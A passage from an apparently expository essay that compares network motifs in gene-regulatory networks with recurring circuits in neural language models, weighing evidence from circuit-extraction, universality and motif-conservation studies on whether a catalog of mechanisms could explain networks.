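- They replaced the model's internal activity at the end of one prompt with its activity from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

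The replacement test is weaker than its score suggests, because it worked best in late layers, where the model may already have copied the answer. It therefore shows that the model represents its answer in the same form for rare and common words, but gives less evidence about how the model found that answer.

The band from which the connections came also kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Setting the ablated connections to zero eliminated this advantage, but the three largest models then performed so badly that the test could detect little. When the connections were set to average values instead, the other bands in the largest model gained only about two-thirds as much as the original band, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evidence is good that most of the structural difference has no matching difference in function,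 but it doesn't rule out a weak specialization.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when two existed. They trained ten small models on a task in which the first token determined whether to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on separate components in six of the models. In those six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test therefore distinguished real specialization from phantom specialization, but only in small models built for the purpose.

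On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the subject, band-specific connections again transferred well, at 94 to 99 percent. But circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, so the size difference seems specific to copying.

These findings count against a catalog of wiring diagrams but offer fairly good support for a catalog of mechanisms. Searching for an exact match to one of the 75 diagrams would have missed most of the others. But 85 to 100 percent of the previous-token heads and induction heads, which carry out the familiar copying mechanism, were in the shared core. A researcher whose catalog had an entry for induction could therefore have recognized what the circuits had in common.

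### Why the same behavior has several circuits

Part of the variation comes from the extraction method. Suppose connections *p* and *q* carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. ACDC discards whichever it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and keeps the other, which is now essential. With 20 such pairs, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, equally good circuits, and a slight change in the prompts can determine which one ACDC returns.

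Similarly, when extraction was repeated in the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other sets of prompts as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most of the extractions share. This repetition takes considerable computing time, since the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each.

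The result also depends on the level of detail in the test. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the method discarded. This raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look complete in such a test even when its listed connections account for only a small part of the measured accuracy.

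Better extraction may still leave several explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues (2025) in small networks that computed simple logical functions. The search found several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. This is a problem even for catalog entries that describe mechanisms, because two researchers could describe the same circuit differently and both descriptions could pass the usual tests.

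Some differences between circuits may be real. Franco and colleagues (2026) examined how models complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The circuits for individual prompts fell into families by sentence structure. One attention head kept its general role across these families but carried different internal signals. The researchers didn't test whether a circuit from one family would work on another, so they can't say how much of the variation affects what the circuits compute.

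The circuit also depends on which behavior a researcher wants to explain. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for internal concepts as well as for the next word. They measured each concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activity in one layer. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ablating the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next word. Ablating those that appeared only in the next-word graph changed the next word every time and left the score at 101.8. Both graphs described the same prompts, so a catalog must also record which behavior each circuit explains.

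The graphs for a single concept shared a core of features but varied around it from prompt to prompt, much as the Pythia circuits did. Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy from statistics of the graphs, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't show that structure alone reveals function, because the statistics included the strengths of connections and features. They also predicted only how well a probe could detect the concept, not what the circuit computes.

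### Do readable weights solve the problem?

Unlike biologists, researchers who study neural networks can read every weight exactly and run the network on any input as often as they like. They therefore have the signs and strengths that Ingram and colleagues lacked, and a program can label thousands of copies of a circuit without laboratory experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the weights to check their account of copying. They found that the weights of heads that attended like induction heads better matched the output of earlier previous-token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers did.

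This removes most of the measurement problem, but a weight means little by itself. If a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, changing them to 6 and 1 leaves the network's behavior the same, provided the neuron's other weights change in proportion. A catalog entry that listed typical weights would miss the rescaled version, so entries have to describe combinations of weights that rescaling doesn't change, such as the total effect of one feature on another.

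Even those combinations don't fully determine what a circuit does on a given input. Because of superposition, one weight can stand for many connections between features, and which tokens an attention head attends to depends on the text as well as on the weights. Ingram and colleagues pointed out that biologists usually don't know what signals reach a motif. Interpretability researchers can record the equivalent signals in a model, but only for the prompts they try.

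So wiring is a poor way to index a catalog in both fields, and a useful entry has to describe a mechanism. An entry for induction would describe how the previous-token head and the induction head work together, and include predictions about which inputs activate them and what fails after ablation. A program could check these predictions on each suspected copy, which would keep *r* low even if the copies had different connections.

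The ablation test could make a correct entry look wrong. When researchers ablate an important attention head, other heads sometimes increase their contribution and make up for part of the loss, so the model could keep copying text after the head is gone. To check whether the entry is wrong, researchers would have to find the backup heads and ablate them too.

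## Comparisons across species, models and tasks

A catalog entry saves work in a new network only if the mechanism it describes also forms there. Researchers have tested this by comparing species, models trained from different random starting weights, and models of different sizes. They have also compared the circuits that one model uses for different tasks. How much recurrence they find depends on what they count as the same circuit.

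### Separate origins

If all the feed-forward loops in a genome were copies of one ancestral loop, copying alone could explain their number, so the number would be weak evidence that the loop is useful. The evidence would be stronger if the loop had arisen many times from unrelated genes. In *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, Conant and Wagner (2003) looked for such copies in *E. coli* and yeast.

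They treated two loops as copies only if the two A genes resembled each other, the two B genes did, and the two C genes did. Genes counted as similar if their proteins had sequences close enough to suggest that one gene began as a duplicate of the other. Loops related in this way form a family, and a loop without copies is a family of one. With *F* families among *n* circuits, the index of common ancestry is

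*I* = 1 − *F*/*n*

The index is 0 if every circuit arose separately and close to 1 if they all descend from a single ancestor.

| Organism | Pattern | Circuits | Families | Largest family | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Feed-forward loop | 48 | 44 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Yeast | Bi-fan | 542 | 435 | 49 | 0.20 |
| *E. coli* | Feed-forward loop | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| *E. coli* | Bi-fan | 27 | 27 | 1 | 0 |

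In yeast, 43 of the 48 loops have no copies and the other five form one family, which makes 44 families if each loop without copies counts as its own. Yeast has so many duplicate genes that some loops would be grouped together by chance. Conant and Wagner calculated that chance alone would give about 47 families, and 44 isn't significantly fewer. They concluded that natural selection had repeatedly produced the same good designs. They suggested that if evolution ran again, transcription circuits "might come out just about the same".

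The data support separate origins better than they support good design. The family test, however, detects only the duplication of whole loops. Duplicating a single self-regulating factor can also create loops, as in the earlier example, and the test would count each of those loops as having a separate origin.

If duplicating single factors had produced most of the loops, a factor whose duplicate belongs to a loop should be more likely to belong to one itself. Conant and Wagner checked this in a second test. In yeast, the probability rose only from 38 to 42 percent, which wasn't significant. But the test included just 112 yeast factors, so it could have missed a modest effect.

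Studies of yeast and human networks suggest that gene duplication helped form some network motifs. About 100 million years ago, an ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its entire genome, which lets biologists work out the history of many present-day motifs. In *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, Ward and Thornton (2007) used this event to study bi-fans and feed-forward loops. They found that these motifs formed mainly in two ways. Some formed when genes gained new regulators, which Ward and Thornton attribute to natural selection, and others formed when transcription factors duplicated. *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* reports that these motifs are also enriched in duplicated genes in human networks.

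Duplication may matter even more for individual arrows. Holding's *Copies key for gene networks* reports research by Sarah Teichmann and Madan Babu suggesting that duplication could account for up to 90 percent of the interactions in gene networks. This is compatible with the yeast loops having separate origins, because the arrows a duplicated gene inherits can become part of a loop that no ancestor had. The pattern could therefore keep arising because of selection, the way genomes mutate, or both.

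### Do species keep their motifs?

Conservation is a more direct test of usefulness. If a motif matters because its genes work together, related species should tend to keep all of its genes or lose all of them. *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola, 2005) tested this by comparing baker's yeast with four related species. The five yeasts differ from one another about as much as the animals in the phylum that includes sea squirts, fish and humans.

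The study's network combined directed links between genes with physical contacts between proteins. For every connected group of three genes, the study measured how consistently the genes occurred together in the other species. Of 9,962 groups, 481 were copies of over-represented patterns, or motifs, and these were no better conserved than connected groups in general (*P* = 0.35). The method could detect some conservation, since connected genes gave clearly different results from genes picked at random.

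The comparison is less sensitive than these numbers suggest because the sets it compares share many genes. The network's 504 two-gene and three-gene motif copies contain only 256 different genes, many of which belong to other groups too. The test also measures only whether a species has the genes. A species could keep all three genes of a loop but lose the connections between them, or rebuild the same loop with other genes.

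Mazurie and colleagues also examined several well-understood yeast pathways. The drug-resistance pathway contains eight feed-forward loops, all built on the regulators *PDR1* and *PDR3*. A feed-forward loop can delay its response only if A controls B strongly enough and both act together on C. In this pathway, the link between the two regulators is weak, they respond to different signals, and they don't have to be active at the same time, so the cell doesn't seem to use the loops as delays. In the pathway for scarce nitrogen, the accepted explanation works without mentioning the motifs.

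These cases and the successful *E. coli* experiments on arabinose, galactose and flagella genes together suggest that a feed-forward loop sometimes does what its catalog entry predicts and sometimes does nothing recognizable. Both sets come from well-studied pathways, and neither is a random sample.

Perhaps only a few patterns matter, and averaging over all patterns hides their conservation. In *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007) looked for "functionally enriched" patterns, whose genes tend to share a biological role. They started from a yeast map with 7,074 interactions and used the parts active in each of five conditions: the cell cycle, spore formation, DNA damage, stress, and the switch to a new food source when sugar runs out.

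The enriched patterns were evolutionarily young. Meshi and colleagues scored each gene from 0 to 4 by how many of yeast's ancestors probably had a version of it. Two patterns were enriched under stress, and one of them was also enriched during the change of food source. In 96 percent of their copies, all three genes scored zero, meaning that even yeast's most recent ancestor in the analysis probably lacked them. About 15 percent of regulatory genes scored above 1, so the method could recognize older genes.

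This result is easy to misread because the same patterns also had high "conservation coherency". That score is high when the genes in a group are about the same age, and these genes were equally recent. In the complete map, which doesn't separate the conditions, Meshi and colleagues found no significant relation between enrichment and age.

They also tested the link between frequency and function that Alon's group had proposed. The feed-forward loop was over-represented in three of the five conditions but functionally enriched in only one, spore formation. Across all the patterns, they found no significant relation between over-representation and enrichment. Meshi and colleagues took the enrichment as a sign that some of the patterns have a function, but they objected to using frequency to find them. However, shared annotation is an indirect measure of function, because a feed-forward loop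 could link two processes with different labels and still do something useful.

In maps of physical contact between proteins, by contrast, proteins in tightly connected groups are much more likely than other proteins to have counterparts in distant species. In many of these groups, the proteins are all parts of one molecular machine that fails if it loses a part, so the groups are poor evidence about the arrows in a transcription network.

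### The same patterns with different arrows

Conservation looks stronger when researchers compare whole networks instead of the members of each motif. *Comparative analysis of regulatory information and circuits across distant species* (Boyle, Araya and colleagues, 2014) mapped where 165 human, 93 worm and 52 fly regulatory factors bind to DNA. The three networks had a similar overall structure, although many individual connections had changed. The feed-forward loop was the most abundant motif in all three species (University of Lausanne summary, 2014).

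*Conservation of trans-acting circuitry during mammalian regulatory evolution* (Stergachis, Neph and colleagues, 2014) compares humans and mice, which are much closer relatives, and gives a clearer idea of how much persists at each level. Only about 20 percent of the sites where transcription factors attach to mouse DNA have a human counterpart, but nearly half of the regulatory connections between the factors persist, because new attachment sites often replace lost ones. The overall architecture of the two networks is nearly identical.

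If half of the arrows in a mouse network also exist in humans, and each survives independently, then about one in eight mouse feed-forward loops would exist intact in humans, because a loop needs all three of its arrows. A biologist using a catalog of mouse loops could predict that human cells contain many feed-forward loops, but would usually be wrong about which human genes form them. The share of intact loops would be higher if natural selection preserves loops as units.

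The function of the loops may also explain little of the similarity between species. Species whose networks grow by the same kinds of mutation would have similar hubs, and hubs alone can produce many loops. In *An approach to evaluate the topological significance of motifs and other patterns*, the feed-forward loop was the only pattern over-represented in *E. coli*, yeast and mammals alike, but over-represented patterns were no more important than others for keeping the network connected.

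Plants are one case where the type of data matters. *ComPlEx* compares thale cress, poplar and rice using networks that link genes whose activity rises and falls together. Within groups of genes that share a role, the feed-forward loop was the most conserved motif, at 41 percent, and the bi-fan came third, at 35 percent. Feed-forward loops occurred mainly in responses to stimuli, and bi-fans mainly in shoot and flower development.

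This is some evidence that a pattern's role persists across species. However, if gene A's activity correlates with B's, and B's with C's, then A's often correlates with C's too. Networks built from correlations therefore tend to contain triangles even where A doesn't control C directly.

The choice of random networks as a baseline also affects these comparisons. In the fly network, a standard program found eight three-node motifs, but the algorithm of Megraw and colleagues, which allows for hubs and self-loops, retained only four of them. Two species can therefore appear to share a motif because the same unsuitable baseline exaggerates it in both.

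### A family of solutions

Neural networks allow a cleaner test of recurrence, because researchers can train the same design many times and inspect every weight. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this with networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always amounts to a single operation in the set. For example, turning the hand of a 12-hour clock by nine hours and then by five is the same as turning it by two.

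For a clock with 113 positions, the network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to choose the right sum, *c*. It gives each possible answer a score of roughly

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies *k*. At the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the second-best answer would get 0.998 and the network could easily confuse the two. Adding frequencies widens the gap because each one has different near misses.

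A 113-position clock has 56 distinct frequencies, and a trained network uses only a handful of them. There are about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Networks trained from different starting points end up using different sets, so their weights can look unrelated even when they all compute the same kind of sum.

Other groups need a more general version. The network uses tables of numbers, called matrices, instead of cosines. Each element has its own matrix, and the matrices multiply in the same way as the elements combine. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, and every finite group has a limited list of basic ones. The group of all reorderings of five objects has seven. Chughtai and colleagues reported that the networks always used representations from this list, but which ones they learned, and in what order, varied from run to run. The researchers called this mixed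 evidence for universality.

The result is more encouraging for a catalog than that verdict suggests. One entry could describe the method and leave a blank for the frequencies or representations, which a program could fill in for each network. It would resemble a single entry for ten curve detectors that differ only in orientation. But researchers wrote this entry using an existing mathematical theory that lists every option, and no comparable theory exists for completing sentences.

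Even here, researchers disagreed about the mechanism. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine reorderings of five or six objects and described a different method. In their account, neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to the third place. If one reordering moves the first object to the third place, and the next moves whatever is in the third place to the fifth, the combination moves the first object to the fifth. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined reordering.

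Cosets and representations are mathematically related, so the same weights can show signs of both. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found further structure that connects the two accounts. They also tested their explanation more strictly by turning it into a proof of a network's minimum accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks that reorder five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

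So more than half of these tiny networks still lacked such a guarantee after three rounds of analysis. Some may use a different mechanism, or the same one in a form that the proof handles badly. Chughtai and colleagues found real agreement between networks, but that didn't ensure that the shared description was complete.

### Neurons and features in different models

Researchers have no list of possible solutions for language models, so they compare the models' parts directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained with five different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting weights. The researchers checked which neurons in different models were active on the same text, using 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had consistent counterparts.

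Those neurons usually had a clear meaning, and most belonged to a few families. That makes them good candidates for catalog entries, but the entries would cover very few of the neurons in the next model. The figure may underestimate how much the models have in common, because superposition means two models can represent the same feature as different mixtures of neurons. No single pair of neurons would then match, even though both models have the feature.

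Later studies therefore compared features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activity using a large dictionary of features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the standard design for language models, with Mamba models, which replace attention with a running memory, and reported that most features had similar counterparts in the other type of model.

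Mamba models contain an induction circuit with much the same structure as the one in transformers, though it stores information about each token one position later. This is better evidence for a universal mechanism than matching features are, because the two architectures move information between tokens in different ways. However, it covers only one circuit, which is known to be unusually common.

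The dictionaries are less stable than such comparisons require. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds. For one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of their features. Since the model was the same, the differences came entirely from the method of finding features.

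This result complicates comparisons between models. If two models appear to share 30 percent of their features, they might differ in the other 70 percent, or they might be as similar as this method can show. To tell which, researchers first need to know how closely two dictionaries from the same model match. The result also means that a catalog built from one dictionary would omit many features that a second dictionary would find in the same model.

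### Circuits during training and at larger sizes

A catalog would be most valuable if researchers could write it for small models and use it on large ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested how well circuits persist in the Pythia models, which come with 154 saved versions from different points in training. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout 300 billion tokens of training. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

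In one task examined in detail, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit does this in three steps.

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. They include induction heads and, in most of the models, heads that look for duplicate tokens.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to direct attention away from "John".
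3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

To measure each step, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads that should supply the information and compared the effect with that of ablating every head that could supply it. A score of 70 percent means the expected heads account for 70 percent of the total effect. The scores stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and most were above 50 percent. The scores for the name movers and copy-suppression heads were above 70 percent.

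The individual heads were less stable. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. Late in training, another head took over as the main one for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". The model's performance hardly changed. A catalog entry would have stayed accurate throughout this training if it described the three steps, but not if it identified heads by number.

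The steps were also much the same in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This supports reusing catalog entries in larger models, but the researcher has to find the relevant heads again in each one. That search also grows, because larger models had larger circuits on all four tasks (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size). In the formula for the work a catalog requires, *r* would rise with model size even if the entry stayed correct.

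Small differences can also make an entry's predictions wrong. In GPT-2, where researchers first described this circuit, the copy-suppression heads make the model worse at the task by suppressing the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that the same kind of heads help in Pythia. In both models, these heads suppress a repeated word that earlier heads have already made likely. In Pythia, both names are likely by that stage, and the heads suppress "John", the wrong name, because it repeats. A researcher who relied on the GPT-2 entry would have recognized the heads but wrongly expected ablating them to improve performance.

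Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the steps on only this task and one family of models. The tasks had to be simple enough for small models, and the researchers warned that harder tasks may have more possible solutions. They lacked the computing power to extract circuits from the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters). Those models learned the name task more slowly than the middle-sized ones, at a pace closer to the 160-million-parameter model's, so it would be useful to know whether their circuits also differ.

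The best evidence from larger models concerns induction heads, which Crosbie and Shutova ablated in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) make a much broader claim in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They report extracting circuits from models with up to 70 billion parameters, and they report a similarity of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1, between circuits in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

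That figure needs independent confirmation. The method leaves out circuits made of attention heads, which include most of the recurring circuits that researchers understand best, and it leaves 15 to 20 percent of the variation in the models' activity unexplained. Uddin and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity in using ablation to validate the circuits. They report the range of similarity between models as 0.38 to 0.82 in their summary but as 52 to 82 percent in their introduction. Even an accurate score of 0.82 would show only that the circuits look alike, and the Pythia results show that similar-looking circuits can respond differently to ablation.

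### One circuit for two tasks

Interpreting a single model would take less work if it reused the same components across tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared the name task with one in which the model reads a short list of colored objects and gives the color of one of them. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 percent of their attention heads.

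The overlap makes sense because both tasks involve choosing one word from several candidates in the prompt and copying it. Merullo and colleagues also used the name circuit to explain the model's mistakes with colors. The model answered 49.6 percent of the color questions correctly, and some heads that help reject wrong candidates in the name task didn't do so for colors. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

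The researchers used what they learned about how a circuit works on one task to find and correct a fault in another. This kind of prediction would justify an entry in the catalog. The overlap alone would have been much weaker evidence, because two tasks can use the same head for different purposes.

### When every task uses the same parts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10 percent of components that seemed to contribute most. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. The researchers estimated contributions with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the analysis with individual neurons.

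The specificity gap measures how much more a task depends on its own circuit than on the circuits for the other five tasks. It is the drop in the task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when each of the other five is ablated. A gap of zero means that ablating the other circuits reduces accuracy as much, on average, as ablating the task's own.

| Measure | Whole components (EAP-IG / RelP) | Individual neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
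|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points of accuracy | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but they are mostly the same ones for every task. Neurons distinguish the tasks well but vary so much between prompts that the task's circuit describes only a small part of what happens on any one prompt. Reuse of whole components also falls when they are required to appear for every prompt. With EAP-IG, the components that do so make up 38.5 percent of a prompt's circuit on average.

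The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components that share 14 would score 14/26, or 0.54. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average, but circuits that the two methods found for the same task scored only 0.23. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, which is a serious problem for anyone looking up a circuit in a catalog.

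Counting explains part of the overlap between tasks. The smallest Gemma model in the study has 234 components, 26 of them blocks of neurons and the rest attention heads. A circuit with ten percent of these components has about 23. In the Gemma models, more than 93 percent of the components in EAP-IG circuits were blocks, or about 22 of 23. Any two selections of 22 blocks from 26 share at least 18, so circuits of this size would overlap heavily even if the tasks were unrelated.

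High overlap can have at least three causes. The tasks may share an operation, as the name and color tasks seem to. They may all depend on something so general that it explains none of them in particular, as every program on a computer depends on the power supply. Or they may use different features that happen to be in the same block because of superposition, in which case the overlap isn't reuse.

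Ablating a whole component can't separate these causes, since accuracy falls in all three. The study's closer look at a 3-billion-parameter Llama model suggests that general-purpose parts account for some of the overlap. All six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were blocks of neurons and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which contains no information about the task. The other two attended to relevant words in every task, so they could be reusable parts. The researchers haven't yet worked out what the 14 blocks do.

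The components that belong to only one of two circuits weren't very specific to that circuit's task either, since ablating them usually harmed other tasks about as much. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks. So specialized components exist, at least for a task as different from the others as arithmetic.

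Low overlap is also hard to interpret. Neuron circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But prompts for the same task also shared few neurons, and the phantom specialization in the Pythia models shows that different connections can carry out the same computation. Two tasks could therefore share an operation but perform it with different neurons.

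In preliminary tests on Gemma 2, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between prompts. One possible reason is that the dictionary splits a concept into many narrow features, and each prompt activates a different few. If so, grouping related features into families, as Olah hopes to do, might make circuits more consistent without making them the same for every task.

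## Attempts to explain a whole network from its motifs

Even if every circuit in a catalog recurred reliably and behaved the same way in each copy, researchers would still have to work out what the whole network does from a list of its parts. Biologists have tried to do this with motifs since 2002. Their attempts show how much simpler a network looks when redrawn as motifs, and whether the simpler version helps predict anything about the network's behavior.

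### Redrawing a gene network

Shen-Orr and colleagues made the first attempt in the paper where they also counted 40 feed-forward loops in *E. coli*. They redrew the map with symbols for three kinds of pattern: the feed-forward loop; the single-input module, in which one factor alone controls a group of operons; and the dense overlapping regulon, a row of factors that share many targets. The smallest dense overlapping regulon is a bi-fan.

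The new drawing is much easier to read than 519 separate arrows. It shows most operons attached to a single layer of overlapping regulons, so signals usually pass through only a few steps. But the symbol for an overlapping regulon leaves out which combinations of factors switch on which operons, so a biologist couldn't use the drawing to calculate what the cell does when it runs out of glucose.

The symbols also obscure the fact that most motifs overlap. In 2004, researchers charted the overlaps in nearly the same map, where they counted 42 feed-forward loops and 209 bi-fans. All but one of the loops shared a gene or an arrow with another loop, and these 41 formed six clusters. The bi-fans formed two clusters, with only one bi-fan left out. When the researchers combined the two kinds of cluster, almost everything merged into one supercluster.

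Some of the clusters matched known functions. One largely coincided with the flagella genes, and another included many of the genes that *E. coli* uses to adjust to the presence or absence of oxygen. The two have similar wiring, but the flagella cluster is fairly isolated and the oxygen cluster has many connections to other motifs. The researchers thought the two might therefore behave differently.

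They also deleted the supercluster's 250 arrows from the main connected part of the network, which has 467. The network broke into 29 small pieces. Deleting 250 random arrows separated 16 small pieces but left a large connected part. Removing the supercluster was bound to do a lot of damage, because it contains more than half of the arrows and many of the hubs, so the result is weak evidence that motifs hold the network together.

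The results are less favorable to motifs when patterns are tested one at a time. In *An approach to evaluate the topological significance of motifs and other patterns*, deleting an average feed-forward loop from the *E. coli* map disconnected about 1.8 percent of the connected gene pairs. Deleting a plain chain of three genes, which isn't a motif, had an effect of similar size. Both tests measure only whether a path remains in the diagram, and a cell could stop working even with every path intact.

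Motifs might still help if they marked the boundaries of functional units. *Modular analysis of the transcriptional regulatory network of E. coli* (Resendis-Antonio, Freyre-González and colleagues) grouped genes by the number of regulatory steps between them and found eight modules with clear physiological functions. Feed-forward loops tended to lie inside modules, while bi-fans tended to link them, so a bi-fan may be a junction between units instead of a unit itself. Finding the modules also required a method other than looking for motifs. Ma, Buer and Zeng likewise searched for modules from the top down in *Hierarchical structure and modules in the Escherichia coli transcriptional regulatory network* (2004), and considered the modules' relationship to motifs unclear.

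Gorochowski and colleagues (2018) studied how feed-forward loops overlap, for example whether two loops share their first gene or their last. The kinds of overlap were often highly constrained and differed between types of network. The researchers then used this information to predict which nodes are functionally important in the metabolic network of *E. coli*. This comes closer to predicting behavior than redrawing the network does, but it doesn't explain what the important nodes do together.

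### From transistors to a counter

The most complete reconstruction from motifs is of an electronic circuit. In *Coarse-Graining and Self-Dissimilarity of Complex Networks*, Itzkovitz, Levitt and colleagues used a program to try to recover an engineer's plan from the wiring between transistors, without a list of standard parts. They tested it on an 8-bit binary counter.

1. It found all the motifs of three to six nodes.
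2. It sorted the nodes in each copy into inputs, outputs, internal nodes with no outside connections, and mixed nodes that both receive signals from outside and send them there.
3. It chose a small set of patterns that covered as much of the network as possible and had few connections to the rest.
4. It replaced each copy with a simple box and repeated the search on the smaller network.

The program measured a pattern's connections to its surroundings by its number of ports:

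*H* = *I* + *O* + 2*M*

Here *I*, *O* and *M* are the numbers of input, output and mixed nodes. A six-node pattern with two inputs, one output and three internal nodes has three ports, so a box with three ports can stand for six nodes. If the three internal nodes were mixed instead, the pattern would have nine ports, and the box would be more complicated than the six nodes it replaced. A motif therefore simplifies a network only if most of its nodes have no connections outside it.

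| Level | Nodes | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 516 | 686 |
| Logic gates | 99 | 153 |
| Flip-flops, which each store one bit | 59 | 97 |
| Counter units | 42 | 56 |

Four patterns covered the whole transistor network. They corresponded to five kinds of logic gate, because NAND and NOT gates had the same wiring and differed only in the type of transistor at the input. At the top level, the map showed a chain of units that each halve the frequency of the pulses they receive, which is how a binary counter works.

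This was a success, and it reduced the number of nodes twelvefold. But the wiring alone couldn't distinguish a NAND gate from a NOT gate, and a reader has to know what flip-flops do to recognize the counter. The circuit also suited the method well because engineers had built it from exact copies of standard parts. Even so, each level had its own recurring patterns, so a catalog of gates wouldn't have included the flip-flops or the counter units.

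For biology, Itzkovitz and colleagues had to accept approximate copies. They analyzed a map of 94 proteins and 209 interactions involved in signaling in mammalian cells. The program selected a single pattern, the bi-fan, and found nine larger versions of it in which one row of proteins acts on another. The simplified map showed three channels, each a cascade of three such units. These channels matched the ERK, JNK and p38 pathways, through which cells respond to stress and growth factors. The program selected the same pattern under a stricter null model that also preserved how tightly each node's neighbors connect to one another.

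Biologists already knew the three pathways well, so finding them again is good evidence that the method can find real organization. But the map didn't predict how strongly or how quickly any pathway responds. Itzkovitz and colleagues also cautioned that the method works only for networks with a suitable structure.

Evolution may not produce such networks. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), an essay on systems biology, describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit. He started with random settings on a reprogrammable chip and selected the versions that best distinguished a high tone from a low one. After about 4,100 generations, a circuit of at most 100 elements did this very accurately, but it had no recognizable modules. Five elements affected its performance, one of them strongly, even though no wire connected them to the rest of the circuit.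 The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

The five elements must have influenced the others through physical effects that a wiring diagram leaves out, so even a perfect motif count would have missed those effects. The chip shows that selection for performance alone doesn't guarantee separable parts, though the essay acknowledges that a single evolved chip can't show what cells are like.

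### How neighbors change a part

Biological parts are hard to separate partly because using a part's output can change the part's behavior. A transcription factor molecule attached beside one gene isn't available to any other, so each additional target reduces the supply of free molecules. Del Vecchio and colleagues analyzed this effect in 2008 under the name retroactivity.

The feed-forward loop from the arabinose example shows how much this could matter. In that calculation, B had to reach a fifth of its final level before C turned on, which took 19 minutes in a cell that divides every hour. Now suppose, with made-up numbers, that B's final level is 100 and that it can also attach to *n* sites elsewhere on the DNA. Half of these sites are occupied when the free concentration of B is 20. Then

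*B*ₜₒₜₐₗ = *B*_free + *n* · *B*_free/(*B*_free + 20)

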